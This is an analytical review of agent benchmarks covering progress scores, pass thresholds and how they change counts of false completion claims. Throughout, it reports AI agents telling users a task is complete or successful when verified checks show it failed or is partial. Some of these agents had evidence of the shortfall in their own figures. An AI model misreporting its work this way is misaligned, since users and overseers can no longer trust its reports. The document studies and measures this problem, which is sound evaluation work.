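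The same problem affects graphs of progress over time. Ma and colleagues found that most of the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) stopped making progress after about six steps. Because progress rate is a running maximum, it cannot fall, so a flat line may come from an agent that is stuck or from one that is destroying its earlier work.

AgentBoard's agents claim completion by taking an action. On the browsing tasks, agents are told to use "stop [Done]" when they believe an operation is complete, and the tool tasks have a "finish" action. CodeLlama-34b often left this action out. On the database questions, it had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0 to 52.5 per cent) but a lower success rate (13.3 to 25.0 per cent). Ma and colleagues attribute this pattern to the missing "finish" actions and see the progress rate as better in this respect because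 such habits affect it less. They are right when the aim is to compare abilities, but a measure that hardly changes when an agent fails to say it has finished is also unlikely to change when an agent says so too early.

### The best of several runs

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) takes the best of several runs, whereas AgentBoard takes the best moment of one run. It extends the progress rate to conversations between an agent and a simulated user, for instance about changing a flight. Each subgoal is a short sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model reads the record of the conversation and decides whether the agent met it. A run's progress is the share of subgoals met at the end of the conversation.

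The agent then attempts each task k times. MaxProgressRate@k takes the highest progress among the k runs and averages these maxima over all tasks:

MaxProgressRate@k = average over tasks of max(progress of run 1, …, progress of run k)

If an agent prepares the expense report four times and scores 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, its MaxProgressRate@4 on that task is 1.0 and its mean progress is 0.75. Suppose it writes "The report is complete and sent" each time. If "complete" means that it met every requirement, three of the four messages are false, but MaxProgressRate@4 uses only the score from the run where the message is true.

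The gap can be large. On the easier airline tasks with a simulated inexperienced user, agents based on Mistral-large averaged 0.53 progress over 20 runs per task, but their MaxProgressRate@20 was 1.00. GPT-4.1 also reached 1.00, with a much higher average of 0.82. The success rates on these tasks are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that there were only five tasks, so the exact values are not very informative. Still, a customer talks to the agent once and gets a typical run, so the average is a better guide for her. Judging what the agent told her requires the score of her own run.

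Chong and colleagues present the maximum as the agent's best performance under random variation, and it suits that purpose. A developer who can check the results and keep the best attempt may well care about it. The researchers also report the mean, and criticise the maximum for failing to distinguish between models on easy tasks.

Peak and final progress can also differ when an agent undoes a subgoal it has completed. For a related measure of how quickly an agent makes progress, Chong and colleagues assume this cannot happen. That is reasonable for a sent message, but less so for a setting or a reservation. If an agent turns the Wi-Fi on and later off again, the record contains both actions, and the sentence "Agent should enable Wifi" doesn't specify whether the subgoal still counts. The judging model has only the record, so it can't check the device.

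### Reaching the goal without every step

Some newer measures still track progress along a path but define the path differently. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses real customer-support tickets from a cloud service and measures the Task Progression Rate, the share of a ticket's subtasks that the agent resolves. On tickets with four checkpoints, GPT-5 resolved every subtask in 9.2 per cent of first attempts, but its average progression rate was 32.9 per cent. The agent receives recorded tool results instead of working on a live system, so a claim that the problem is fixed can't be checked against the system's final state.

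GraceBench compares the agent's path with a map of the app. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tested 11 models on 169 tasks in mobile apps. They represent each app as a graph in which the points are screens and the connections are actions that lead from one screen to another. Each task has a set of required transitions, and the completion rate is

completion rate = required transitions completed / all required transitions

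An agent that makes four of five required transitions scores 0.8. The formula doesn't remove credit if the agent later goes back, so the completion rate shares this weakness with the progress rate.

It also allows the opposite error. With short instructions that stated only the goal, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9 per cent of the tasks, but its average completion rate was 62.6 per cent. If every successful run had completed all its required transitions, the average would have been at least 63.9 per cent, so some successful runs must have skipped some of them. Zhang and colleagues confirm that an agent can reach the target without making every transition on the reference path. An agent that takes such a shortcut can truthfully report that it has finished, even though its completion rate is below 1.

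The instructions affect the completion rate too. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol detailed directions along one working route, its completion rate rose to 73.9 per cent, but its success rate stayed at 63.9, so users would have got the result they wanted equally often. The completion rate seems to partly measure how closely the agent follows the expected route, which matters in software testing but not to someone who just wants the right screen. Ma and colleagues avoided much of this problem in AgentBoard by rewriting the instructions whenever a goal allowed more than one set of subgoals.

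GraceBench's agents end a run with an action called COMPLETE, which amounts to a completion claim. This action doesn't affect the completion rate, which counts only transitions between screens. An agent that declares the task complete on the wrong screen gets the same completion rate as one that takes the same path and runs out of its 15 permitted actions there. Zhang and colleagues also exclude COMPLETE from the steps they use to calculate how often an agent strays from the task.

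## Where the pass threshold is set

Benchmark builders set very different pass thresholds. Chong and colleagues allow any threshold between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent met every subgoal, and count a run as a success if its progress reaches the threshold. They object that a hard threshold discards all differences among the runs below it. But a completion claim is a yes-or-no statement, so checking it against a score requires a threshold or something equivalent.

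### Every requirement, or only the critical ones

Under the strictest rule, a run fails if it misses any criterion. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, such as computing a company's price-earnings ratio from a valuation model and its annual accounts. The researchers use it because the experts included only what each task needs to count as complete, about four criteria per task. The best of the eight models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash (since superseded), passed 24.0 per cent of the time and met 39.5 per cent of the criteria on average. Its failed runs met about a fifth of their criteria on average.

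This rule becomes stricter as the number of criteria grows. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass 81 per cent of tasks with four criteria but only 25 per cent of tasks with 27, the average on OSWorld 2.0. Binary completion on that benchmark also requires passing every checkpoint. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 reached binary completion on 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and on none of the 17 longest, which take at least 163 minutes. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to miss something, though they are also harder in other ways.

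Grader errors add up in the same way. The language model that grades APEX-Agents wrongly failed 1.9 per cent of the criteria that human experts marked as met. If such errors are independent, the grader would fail about 7 per cent of perfect runs on a task with four criteria and about 40 per cent on a task with 27. An agent's true claim to have completed the task would look false on any of these wrongly failed runs.

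A softer rule requires only the criteria that matter most. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 software-engineering tasks with 1,287 criteria, nearly all of which have one of four severities. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every "crux" criterion (the point of the task) and every "critical" one (missing it ruins the work). "Major" and "minor" criteria never block a pass. Only 374 criteria, or 29 per cent, can fail an attempt, so an agent could in principle pass while missing most of the rubric. That seems too lenient for the major criteria, which make up almost half of the total and which Heiner and colleagues say may ruin the work if missed. The rule is still hard to satisfy in practice, as the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2 per cent of its attempts.

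The expense report from the first section, with 8 of 10 points, fails under the APEX-Agents rule. Under the sudo L7 rule, it fails if the designer rates the missing question to the finance director as critical. If the designer rates it as only major, the closing message may decide the outcome, because sudo L7 also grades truthful reporting. Of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 (73 per cent) can fail an attempt, compared with 171 of the 391 (44 per cent) on whether the code works. Heiner and colleagues argue that one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of a colleague's report. So the run with the qualified message could pass while the run with the unqualified message fails.

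### A high total and a floor

When a score adds up points, strong parts can make up for weak ones. Requiring a minimum score for each part limits this. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 77 tasks on the live web, such as finding a studio to rent or comparing offers for a pair of trainers. A language model scores each component of the result from 1 (missing or largely unsatisfied) to 5 (fully satisfactory). A run passes if its weighted total is at least 85 per cent and no component scores below 3.

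A total of 85 per cent corresponds to an average component score of 4.25 out of 5. A correctly formatted answer with every component missing would still get 20 per cent, an average of 1 out of 5, so these percentages don't measure the share of the work done.

Huang and colleagues tested how much their choices matter by rescoring 1,463 runs from 19 combinations of model and agent software:

| Threshold for the total | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
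|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 53.9% | 44.1% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 7.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.7 per cent of its tasks at the lowest threshold and 11.7 per cent at the highest. The ranking of the 19 combinations barely changed between thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, where its rank correlation with the ranking at 85 per cent was at least 0.94. The threshold therefore has little effect on which agent ranks higher, but it greatly changes the measured success rate, and with it any count of false completion claims that treats failed runs as unfinished.

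The floor has much less effect. Removing it added only five passing runs, because a low score on a heavily weighted component usually keeps the total below the threshold anyway. If a task has four equally weighted components and one scores 2, the other three must all score 5 for the run to reach 85 per cent. The floor matters more for components that carry little weight. A run could score 1 on a component worth 10 per cent of the total and still reach 92 per cent. A short question to a finance director might well be such a component, which is a good argument for keeping the floor even though it rarely changes a result.

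A run close to the threshold may pass on one scoring and fail on another. When Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 runs five times each, each run's scores had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a run at 85 or 86 per cent might fail if scored again. Scores can also change because the web does. The average score of one fixed set of results fell from 69.0 to 61.4 per cent within 30 days, as prices and other details on the cited pages changed. An agent's claim to be done refers to the moment it finished, so a grader that checks a month later could mark a true claim as false.

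### Fitting a threshold to data

Someone chose the 85 per cent threshold because it seemed sensible. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) derived a threshold from data, but used it to find "lucky passes", runs in which the code passes its tests despite a poor process. It scored how coding agents work from 0 to 100, with lower scores for habits such as retrying blindly or skipping verification.

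They used Youden's J, a statistic for choosing a threshold when every case has both a score and a known yes-or-no label. For any threshold c,

J(c) = share of "yes" cases scoring at least c − share of "no" cases scoring at least c

J is 1 if the threshold separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The researcher computes J for every possible threshold and picks the one with the highest value. Suppose managers accepted ten expense reports and sent ten others back:

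| Threshold | Accepted reports at or above it | Returned reports at or above it | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues labelled 278 pilot runs by their test results and got a threshold of 46.4, which they rounded up to 47. In the main data, 122 of the 1,136 runs that passed their tests (10.7 per cent) scored below 47, so they counted as lucky.

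The fitted threshold is less objective than it looks. Sahoo and colleagues fitted it to one score, then applied it to a related score that has different weights and gives every passing run 10 extra points. The scores of passing and failing runs also overlapped a lot. In the pilot set, a randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing run only about three quarters of the time.

J also gives equal weight to the two error rates. In the expense example, a manager who would much rather recheck good reports than sign a bad one should choose 0.9, which rejects the last bad report but also three more good ones. Computing J requires a label that comes from outside the score. For completion claims, a natural label would be whether the user accepted the work, which a checkpoint grader does not record.

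### Matching human performance

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, needs a pass or fail for every run because of what it estimates. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it by fitting this curve:

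probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a task of length h.

The curve needs successes and failures, but some of METR's tasks have graded scores, such as how fast a program runs. Kwa and colleagues convert each graded score to a success or failure using a task-specific threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST, a set of software tasks, the threshold is the target score the human testers tried to reach. For RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, it is the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

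Kwa and colleagues also tried the analysis without thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of nearly two hours, about as long as the 110 minutes they report for the newer o3 with thresholds. They think this overstates what the model can do, because averaging 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time. An agent that scores 0.5 on every attempt averages 0.5 without ever reaching a threshold of 0.8. They acknowledge that the graded scores capture more information on the eight-hour tasks.

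Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks with more flexible curves but still counted every run as 1 or 0. Better statistics after that conversion can't recover whether a failed run had scored 0.1 or 0.7.

A threshold based on human performance is meaningful outside the benchmark, but it depends on which people set it and under what conditions. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. People working on RE-Bench could also use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

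The human average is also an odd standard for a completion claim. The RE-Bench testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, so the task had no set end point. If an agent makes a program 20 per cent faster and says so, its statement is true even if people averaged 30 per cent.

A small side experiment by Kwa and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know. They gave models real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the maintainers graded each solution as 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite), 0.25 (needs minor changes before merging), 0.75 (has small flaws but could be merged) or 1 (ready as it is). On this scale, an agent that writes "ready to merge" is right only if its solution scores at least 0.75. Average scores obscure how many solutions meet that threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five attempts at one issue, which is consistent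 with two or three mergeable solutions.

### Benchmarks without a pass rule

Some benchmarks report only a graded score. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, a study of how well agents keep to a requested working time, list the scoring rules of the 18 benchmarks from which they took tasks. Eleven define a pass and seven don't. Six of the eleven only ever return pass or fail, which leaves twelve with graded scores:

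| Benchmark | What the score measures | Rule for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Weighted checkpoints | Every checkpoint met |
| AssistantBench | Accuracy of an answer | Exact match with the reference |
| ProgramBench | Share of hidden tests passed | Every test passed |
| Agents' Last Exam | Task-specific checks | Score of 1 |
| TUA-Bench | Final state of the environment | Score of 1 |
| PaperBench | Weighted checks on replicating a research paper | None |
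| PPTArena | Edits to slides | None |
| WildClawBench | Task-specific checks | None |
| METR public tasks | Win rate in a game, or share of tests passed | None |
| PostTrainBench | Accuracy of a model that the agent trained | None |
| ALE-Bench | Result in a programming contest | None |
| YC-Bench | Final funds of a simulated company | None |

All five graded benchmarks with a pass rule require full marks. ProgramBench also labels programs "near-resolved" if they pass at least 95 per cent of the tests. Individual checks can still allow some tolerance. On version 1.1 of CORE-Bench, one of the six benchmarks that return only pass or fail, a number counts as correct if it falls within a prediction interval around the expected result.

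A pass rule would make little sense for some of the other seven, since a simulated company can always earn more. In PaperBench, though, an agent could in principle meet every check. The three agents averaged between 32 and 40 per cent in the few PaperBench runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko graded. An agent scoring in that range would clearly be wrong to claim it had fully replicated the paper. The same claim would be harder to judge at 90 per cent, and the benchmark has no rule for deciding.

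Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add no pass rules of their own, partly because they would be choosing the rules after seeing the grades. The same problem arises in studies of completion claims, where a researcher who has already seen the scores and the claims can make the share of false claims look high or low by moving the threshold.

### What a different threshold does to the false-claim count

The following ten invented runs show how this works. In five of them, the agent claimed completion:

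| Score | Runs with a completion claim | Runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who counts a completion claim as false whenever the run fails can report either the share of claims that are false or the share of failed runs in which the agent claims completion. The first figure helps a user who has just read "done" decide whether to believe it, while the second shows a developer how often failures go unreported.

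| Pass threshold | Failed runs | False claims | Share of claims that are false | Share of failures that carry a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/3 = 33% |

Lowering the pass threshold from 1.0 to 0.75 halves the share of completion claims that are false, but raises the share of failures in which the agent claims completion.

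Lowering the pass threshold never raises the share of completion claims that are false. Any run that fails at the lower threshold also fails at the higher one, so every claim that is false at the lower threshold is also false at the higher one. Lowering the threshold therefore can't add false claims, and it doesn't change the total number of claims.

This argument fails for the share of failures that carry a claim, because its denominator, the number of failures, shrinks too. Suppose there are b failures at the higher threshold, a of them with a claim. Lowering the threshold turns m of these failures into passes, k of them with a claim, and at least one failure remains. The share changes from a/b to (a − k)/(b − m), and

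(a − k)/(b − m) > a/b exactly when k/m < a/b

Lowering the pass threshold raises the share of failed runs with a completion claim if claims are rarer among the runs that now pass than they were among all the failures, and lowers it if they are more common. When the threshold drops from 1.0 to 0.85, two runs change from fail to pass, and one of them has a claim. That rate of 1/2 is higher than the 2/7 among all the failures, so the share falls. When the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.75, two more runs change to a pass and neither has a claim, so the share rises.

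The proof covers any change that only loosens the rule, such as removing the floor on EverydayBench or downgrading a sudo L7 criterion from critical to major. It doesn't apply when two rules can each pass runs that the other fails, as with a rule requiring a total of 85 per cent and a rule requiring every critical criterion to be met.

The effect could be large on real data. EverydayBench does not count completion claims, but suppose the agents had claimed completion in all 1,463 rescored runs. There would be 675 false claims (46 per cent) with a threshold of 75 per cent, 999 (68 per cent) with 85 per cent and 1,355 (93 per cent) with 95 per cent. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed completion would be 100 per cent at all three thresholds.

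The choice of threshold can also change which agent has the higher rate of false claims. Suppose two agents each claim completion five times. The first scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the second scores 1.0 four times and 0.3 once. With a threshold of 1.0, 60 per cent of the first agent's claims are false, compared with 20 per cent of the second's. With a threshold of 0.85, none of the first agent's claims are false, and the second's rate is still 20 per cent. If a study publishes the score of every run in which an agent claimed completion, readers can check whether its ranking depends on the threshold.

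### One threshold or two

A benchmark builder could use the same threshold to decide whether an agent is capable and whether its "done" is true. This works best when every criterion is essential, as on APEX-Agents, because an agent that misses any criterion has left the task incomplete, so its claim of completion is false. Fixing a single threshold before the runs also prevents a researcher from choosing a second one that produces a convenient number of false claims.

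The case for two thresholds is that builders often choose a pass threshold for reasons unrelated to what "done" means. Li and colleagues, for example, pass runs at 95 per cent on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench because requiring every point would leave most models tied at zero. That is a good reason to accept 95 per cent as a measure of capability, but an agent that scores 96 per cent and writes that it has met every requirement is still making a false statement, even though its run passes.

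The reverse can happen when a benchmark tests for requirements that nobody stated. The sudo L7 agents never see the rubric, and Huang and colleagues expect agents to infer needs, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. In four high-scoring configurations on EverydayBench, 57.3% of components fell short of full marks, and 16.5% of all components did so because the agent missed such a need. A capable assistant should notice these needs, so it is fair to lower its score for missing them. It is much less clear that the agent's claim to be "done" is false when it did everything the user asked for.

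Heiner and colleagues grade truthfulness as part of the pass rule, which prevents an agent from passing a task if it misreports something critical. But a failed run may then contain finished work. If an agent completes the code but falsely says that it ran a particular test, the attempt may fail because of that claim. A researcher who counts every completion claim on a failed run as false would wrongly conclude that the code was unfinished. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking the separate verdicts on each criterion instead of relying on the pass rate alone.

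Two thresholds seem better on balance than one. The pass threshold can reflect the level of capability the builder wants to measure, while an unqualified "done" should require everything the task explicitly asked for. Near misses should be rechecked in case the grader is wrong. On a benchmark like APEX-Agents, the two thresholds are largely the same. In the ten-run example, with a pass threshold of 0.85 and a claim threshold of 1.0, five runs pass and two of the five completion claims are false. One of the false claims came from a run that scored 0.9 and passed, so a single threshold of 0.85 would have counted that claim as true.

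## Counting every shortfall as a false claim

The simplest test of a completion claim counts it as false whenever the verified outcome falls short of the whole task, no matter by how much. "The report is complete and sent" is then false for the expense report with 8 of 10 points, and it would be equally false with 2 points. To apply this rule, a researcher has to establish whether the agent claimed to be done and whether the work was done, and both are harder to establish than they sound.

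### Confident messages after failed conversations

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applied the strict rule to 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. A run scores 1 if the final state of the environment matches the task specification and 0 otherwise. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of the runs, and Advani searched the closing messages of these failures for phrases that signal completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that signal failure or a handover ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human", "shall I proceed"). A message with only completion phrases counts as a false success, one with only failure or handover phrases counts as an honest failure, and one with both or neither counts as ambiguous.

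| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

These percentages are shares of failures, and most runs succeeded, so the share of claims that are false is much lower. If the agents claimed success in all 8,146 successful runs, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7 per cent. The true share is higher if some successful runs ended without a claim. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for the airline alone and 12 per cent for the shop alone.

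The 3 per cent in telecom comes from only 15 runs. Advani points out that the simulated telecom customer can check the state of the phone independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent has access. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work is harder to mislead. This explanation is plausible, but tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, and Advani presents the link as a hypothesis. The share of failures with a false success also varied widely between models, from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

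The phrase lists are crude, so Advani checked them against human judgement on 200 failures, half of which the lists had labelled false successes and half honest failures. The human labels matched 91.5 per cent of the lists' labels (Cohen's kappa 0.86) and confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes. That is good agreement, and higher than GPT-5's 83.5 per cent with the same definitions. But the sample left out the ambiguous messages, and 11 of the 17 disagreements were over messages that mixed assertion with hedging.

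An agent that has finished part of a task should ideally send a mixed message. The unqualified message about the expense report contains "is complete", so the phrase lists would label it a false success. The qualified message says that the report "is saved" and that the agent "did not resolve" one expense. Neither phrase is on the lists, so this candid message would count as ambiguous. If the agent had written "has been saved" instead, the lists would have labelled the message a false success, even though it is true. Mixed messages are probably rare in customer service, where agents mostly either report an action or hand the customer over. They should be much more common on long tasks with many parts, so a researcher who borrowed these lists would have to test them again.

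The binary outcome can also cause an accurate message to be counted as a false success. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel one flight and move another. The agent cancels the first, fails to move the second, and writes, "Your reservation has been cancelled." The run scores 0 and the message contains a completion phrase, so it counts as a false success. The message may mislead the customer, but it is accurate. Advani's data also can't show how far the failed runs had got when the agent claimed success.

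### Agents that can only report success

Advani avoided the phrase lists altogether in a second data set, from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps for e-mail, payments, music and shopping. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and the benchmark's tests check separately whether the apps are in the right state. The published runs come from four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) and four agent designs:

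| Agent design | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote no status |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

Agents of the first two designs never wrote "fail", whatever happened. Advani left both designs out because a field that always has the same value is no evidence of how the agent judged its own work. For these agents, "success" in effect means "I have stopped". Excluding them makes sense in a study of self-assessment. The distinction matters less when a program reads the field and starts the next job, since the program acts on "success" in either case. Applied literally, the strict rule would also count every wrong "success" from the excluded designs as a false claim.

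For the two remaining designs, Advani found 1,879 failed runs with a status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them, or 75.8 per cent. This total leaves out a further 1,042 runs that ended without any status. If all of those count as failures without a claim, the share falls to 49 per cent. On tau2-bench, Advani kept the ambiguous messages in the total. Without them, the overall share there would rise from 36 to 45 per cent. The gap between the two benchmarks therefore comes partly from the choice of denominator. Advani also warns against comparing them directly because the models and tasks differ.

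In the table, the two remaining designs reported "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports, or 71 per cent, were wrong. If an agent rarely succeeds but usually claims success, nearly all of its success claims will be false. The 71 per cent share is ten times the minimum share for tau2-bench, mainly because these older agents failed most of their tasks.

Many of these false claims probably came from runs with little or no progress rather than from near misses. The best predictors of a false "success" were long sequences of reading, such as fetching a list of payments again and again, without any action that changed something. On the easiest tasks, the agents made an average of 23 calls before a false "success" and 37 before an honest "fail". But the number of calls is a poor substitute for a checkpoint score, and on the hardest tasks the order was reversed, with 51 calls before a false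 "success" and 34 before a "fail".

### Progress and false completion in separate columns

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, recorded both progress and false claims. It tested models from 2024 on 120 tasks on a Linux desktop and an Android phone. Its completion ratio is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached. An agent can end a run early by declaring the task complete, and the run counts as a "false completion" if the task is unfinished. Runs can also end because the agent reaches the 15-step limit or produces an invalid action.

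False completions made up between 0.83 and 28.33 per cent of all tasks, depending on the model and the number of agents. The rate was highest for Claude 3 Opus when one agent planned and a second turned the plans into actions. That pair ended 34 of the 120 tasks with a false completion and succeeded on 4, so at least 89 per cent of its completion claims were false. A single agent using the same model had the same success rate (3.33 per cent) and a slightly higher completion ratio (19.60 compared with 16.48 per cent), but its false completion rate was only 10 per cent. Success rate and completion ratio alone would not have shown most of the difference between the two setups. Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of multi-agent setups to information lost between agents.

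A low count of false completions can also mislead. Pixtral-12B had only one, but it reached the step limit in three quarters of its runs. An agent that runs out of steps can't falsely claim to have finished, so a benchmark with a tight limit will record fewer false completions than one that lets agents decide when to stop.

Xu, Chen and colleagues report the completion ratio and the rate of false completions, but do not break one down by the other. The 34 false completions could all have come from runs that met most checkpoints, or from runs that met none.

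### Re-running the grader before judging the claim

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses partial scores and tests each claim. It examines finished runs on 108 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of professional work. The five agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers used the benchmark's thresholds to sort every score into a pass, partial or fail band.

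Their test of a claim works as follows:

1. A program runs the task's own grader again on the files the agent left behind.
2. It treats the result as a verified pass or as a failure. A partial score never counts as a verified pass.
3. A pattern matcher reads the agent's last message and decides whether it claims success.
4. If the message claims success and the second grading shows a genuine failure, the claim is false. If the grader can't reproduce a result, the claim stays unconfirmed.

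The grader could not run again for 11 of the 108 tasks, which leaves 97 tasks per agent.

The second grading is meant to separate false claims from grading errors. Eight recorded failures passed when graded again, so a claim of success on those runs would have been true. The opposite disagreement was more common, with 36 of 102 recorded passes failing the second time. Running the grader five times on the same output always gave the same verdict, which rules out chance. It doesn't rule out a systematic difference between the original environment and the later one, such as a missing program or file, which would make some true claims count as false.

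For partial scores, both gradings produce the same number, and the only question is whether it is good enough. Sediqin and colleagues treated 165 of the 167 partial runs as not passed, and the other two could not be verified.

The rule has one exemption, which covers packaging errors such as saving a file as result.csv when the grader expects results.csv. If the task never specified the name, the values match the reference, and the agent has not made a false claim, the run can move up from failure to success. This sensibly avoids penalizing an agent for a requirement nobody told it about. No run qualified, because whenever a packaging error was the deciding fault, the values were also wrong.

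### Hard and soft claims

Sediqin and colleagues found between 17 and 55 false claims per agent. The table adds the number of runs that failed the second grading, calculated from their published counts, since only those runs can contain a false claim under the rule:

| Agent | Runs that failed the second grading | False claims | Share of these runs | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 55 | 70% | 26 | 29 |
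| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 40 | 49% | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83 | 35 | 42% | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85 | 27 | 32% | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79 | 17 | 22% | 15 | 2 |

A claim is hard if the agent reported the work as verified but the work has a concrete defect, such as a missing output file or a failed check on a required value. It is soft if no such defect appears. In a typical soft claim, the agent says that all checks pass when its own numbers were already below the required level. GPT-5.5, a language model, labels each claim hard or soft by majority over three votes, based on the agent's words and the grading results.

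Sonnet 4.6 has by far the most false claims, but if only hard ones count, it drops to joint third with Gemini, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark. Someone worried about broken deliverables would look at the hard claims. However, a soft claim is not necessarily more honest than a hard one, because an agent whose own figures were below the bar had the evidence when it wrote that everything passed, whereas an agent with a hard claim may not have noticed the defect.

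Human annotators checked both judgements for two of the agents. For Sonnet 4.6, they agreed in 48 of 50 cases on whether the last message claimed success, and the pattern matcher came close to their consensus (F1 of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). On hard and soft claims, their kappa was 0.84. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they agreed on all 50 messages and on the severity of 36 of 40 claims, yet kappa for severity was only 0.29. The formula explains why:

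kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Nearly all of that agent's claims are hard, so two annotators who wrote "hard" almost every time would agree on 86 per cent of claims by chance. With 90 per cent observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.29. Kappa is low mostly because the agent made so few soft claims. The labels for these two agents look reliable, but nobody has checked the other three agents' labels in the same way.

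Three newer agents made far fewer false claims on the same 97 tasks, all but one of them hard: 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 for Grok 4.7. False claims fell from 55 with Sonnet 4.6 to 4 with Sonnet 5.5, although the newer model did not finish many more tasks. The benchmark recorded 82 partial or failed runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 77 for Sonnet 5.5, so the drop must come from what the agent wrote. The most natural reading is that Sonnet 5.5 admits shortfalls more often. But the annotators did not check its messages, and the pattern matcher may miss some claims if Sonnet 5.5 phrases them in a new way.

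Sediqin and colleagues also ran the test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only as pass or fail. Opus 5 made a false claim in 47 per cent of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 63 per cent. Both rates are higher than on Agents' Last Exam, so an agent can have a high rate without partial scores to inflate it. The setups differed, though, because the Terminal-Bench runs came from a public leaderboard. Newer versions also did better on Terminal-Bench, with rates of 25 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 31 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only the GPT improvement exceeds the statistical uncertainty.

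### False claims in each score band

Sediqin and colleagues also report the claims by score band, for 50 tasks that all five agents repeated. These counts include only hard claims and only the originally recorded runs. Added up over the five agents, they are as follows, with 95 per cent Wilson intervals calculated from the totals:

| Score band | Runs | Runs with a hard false claim | Share | 95% interval |
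|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 84 | 7 | 8% | 4–16% |
| Partial | 92 | 34 | 37% | 28–47% |
| Fail | 74 | 20 | 27% | 18–38% |

More than a third of the partly finished runs ended with the agent claiming success despite a concrete defect in its work. These runs account for 34 of the 61 hard claims, so excusing every run with partial credit would leave out more than half of them.

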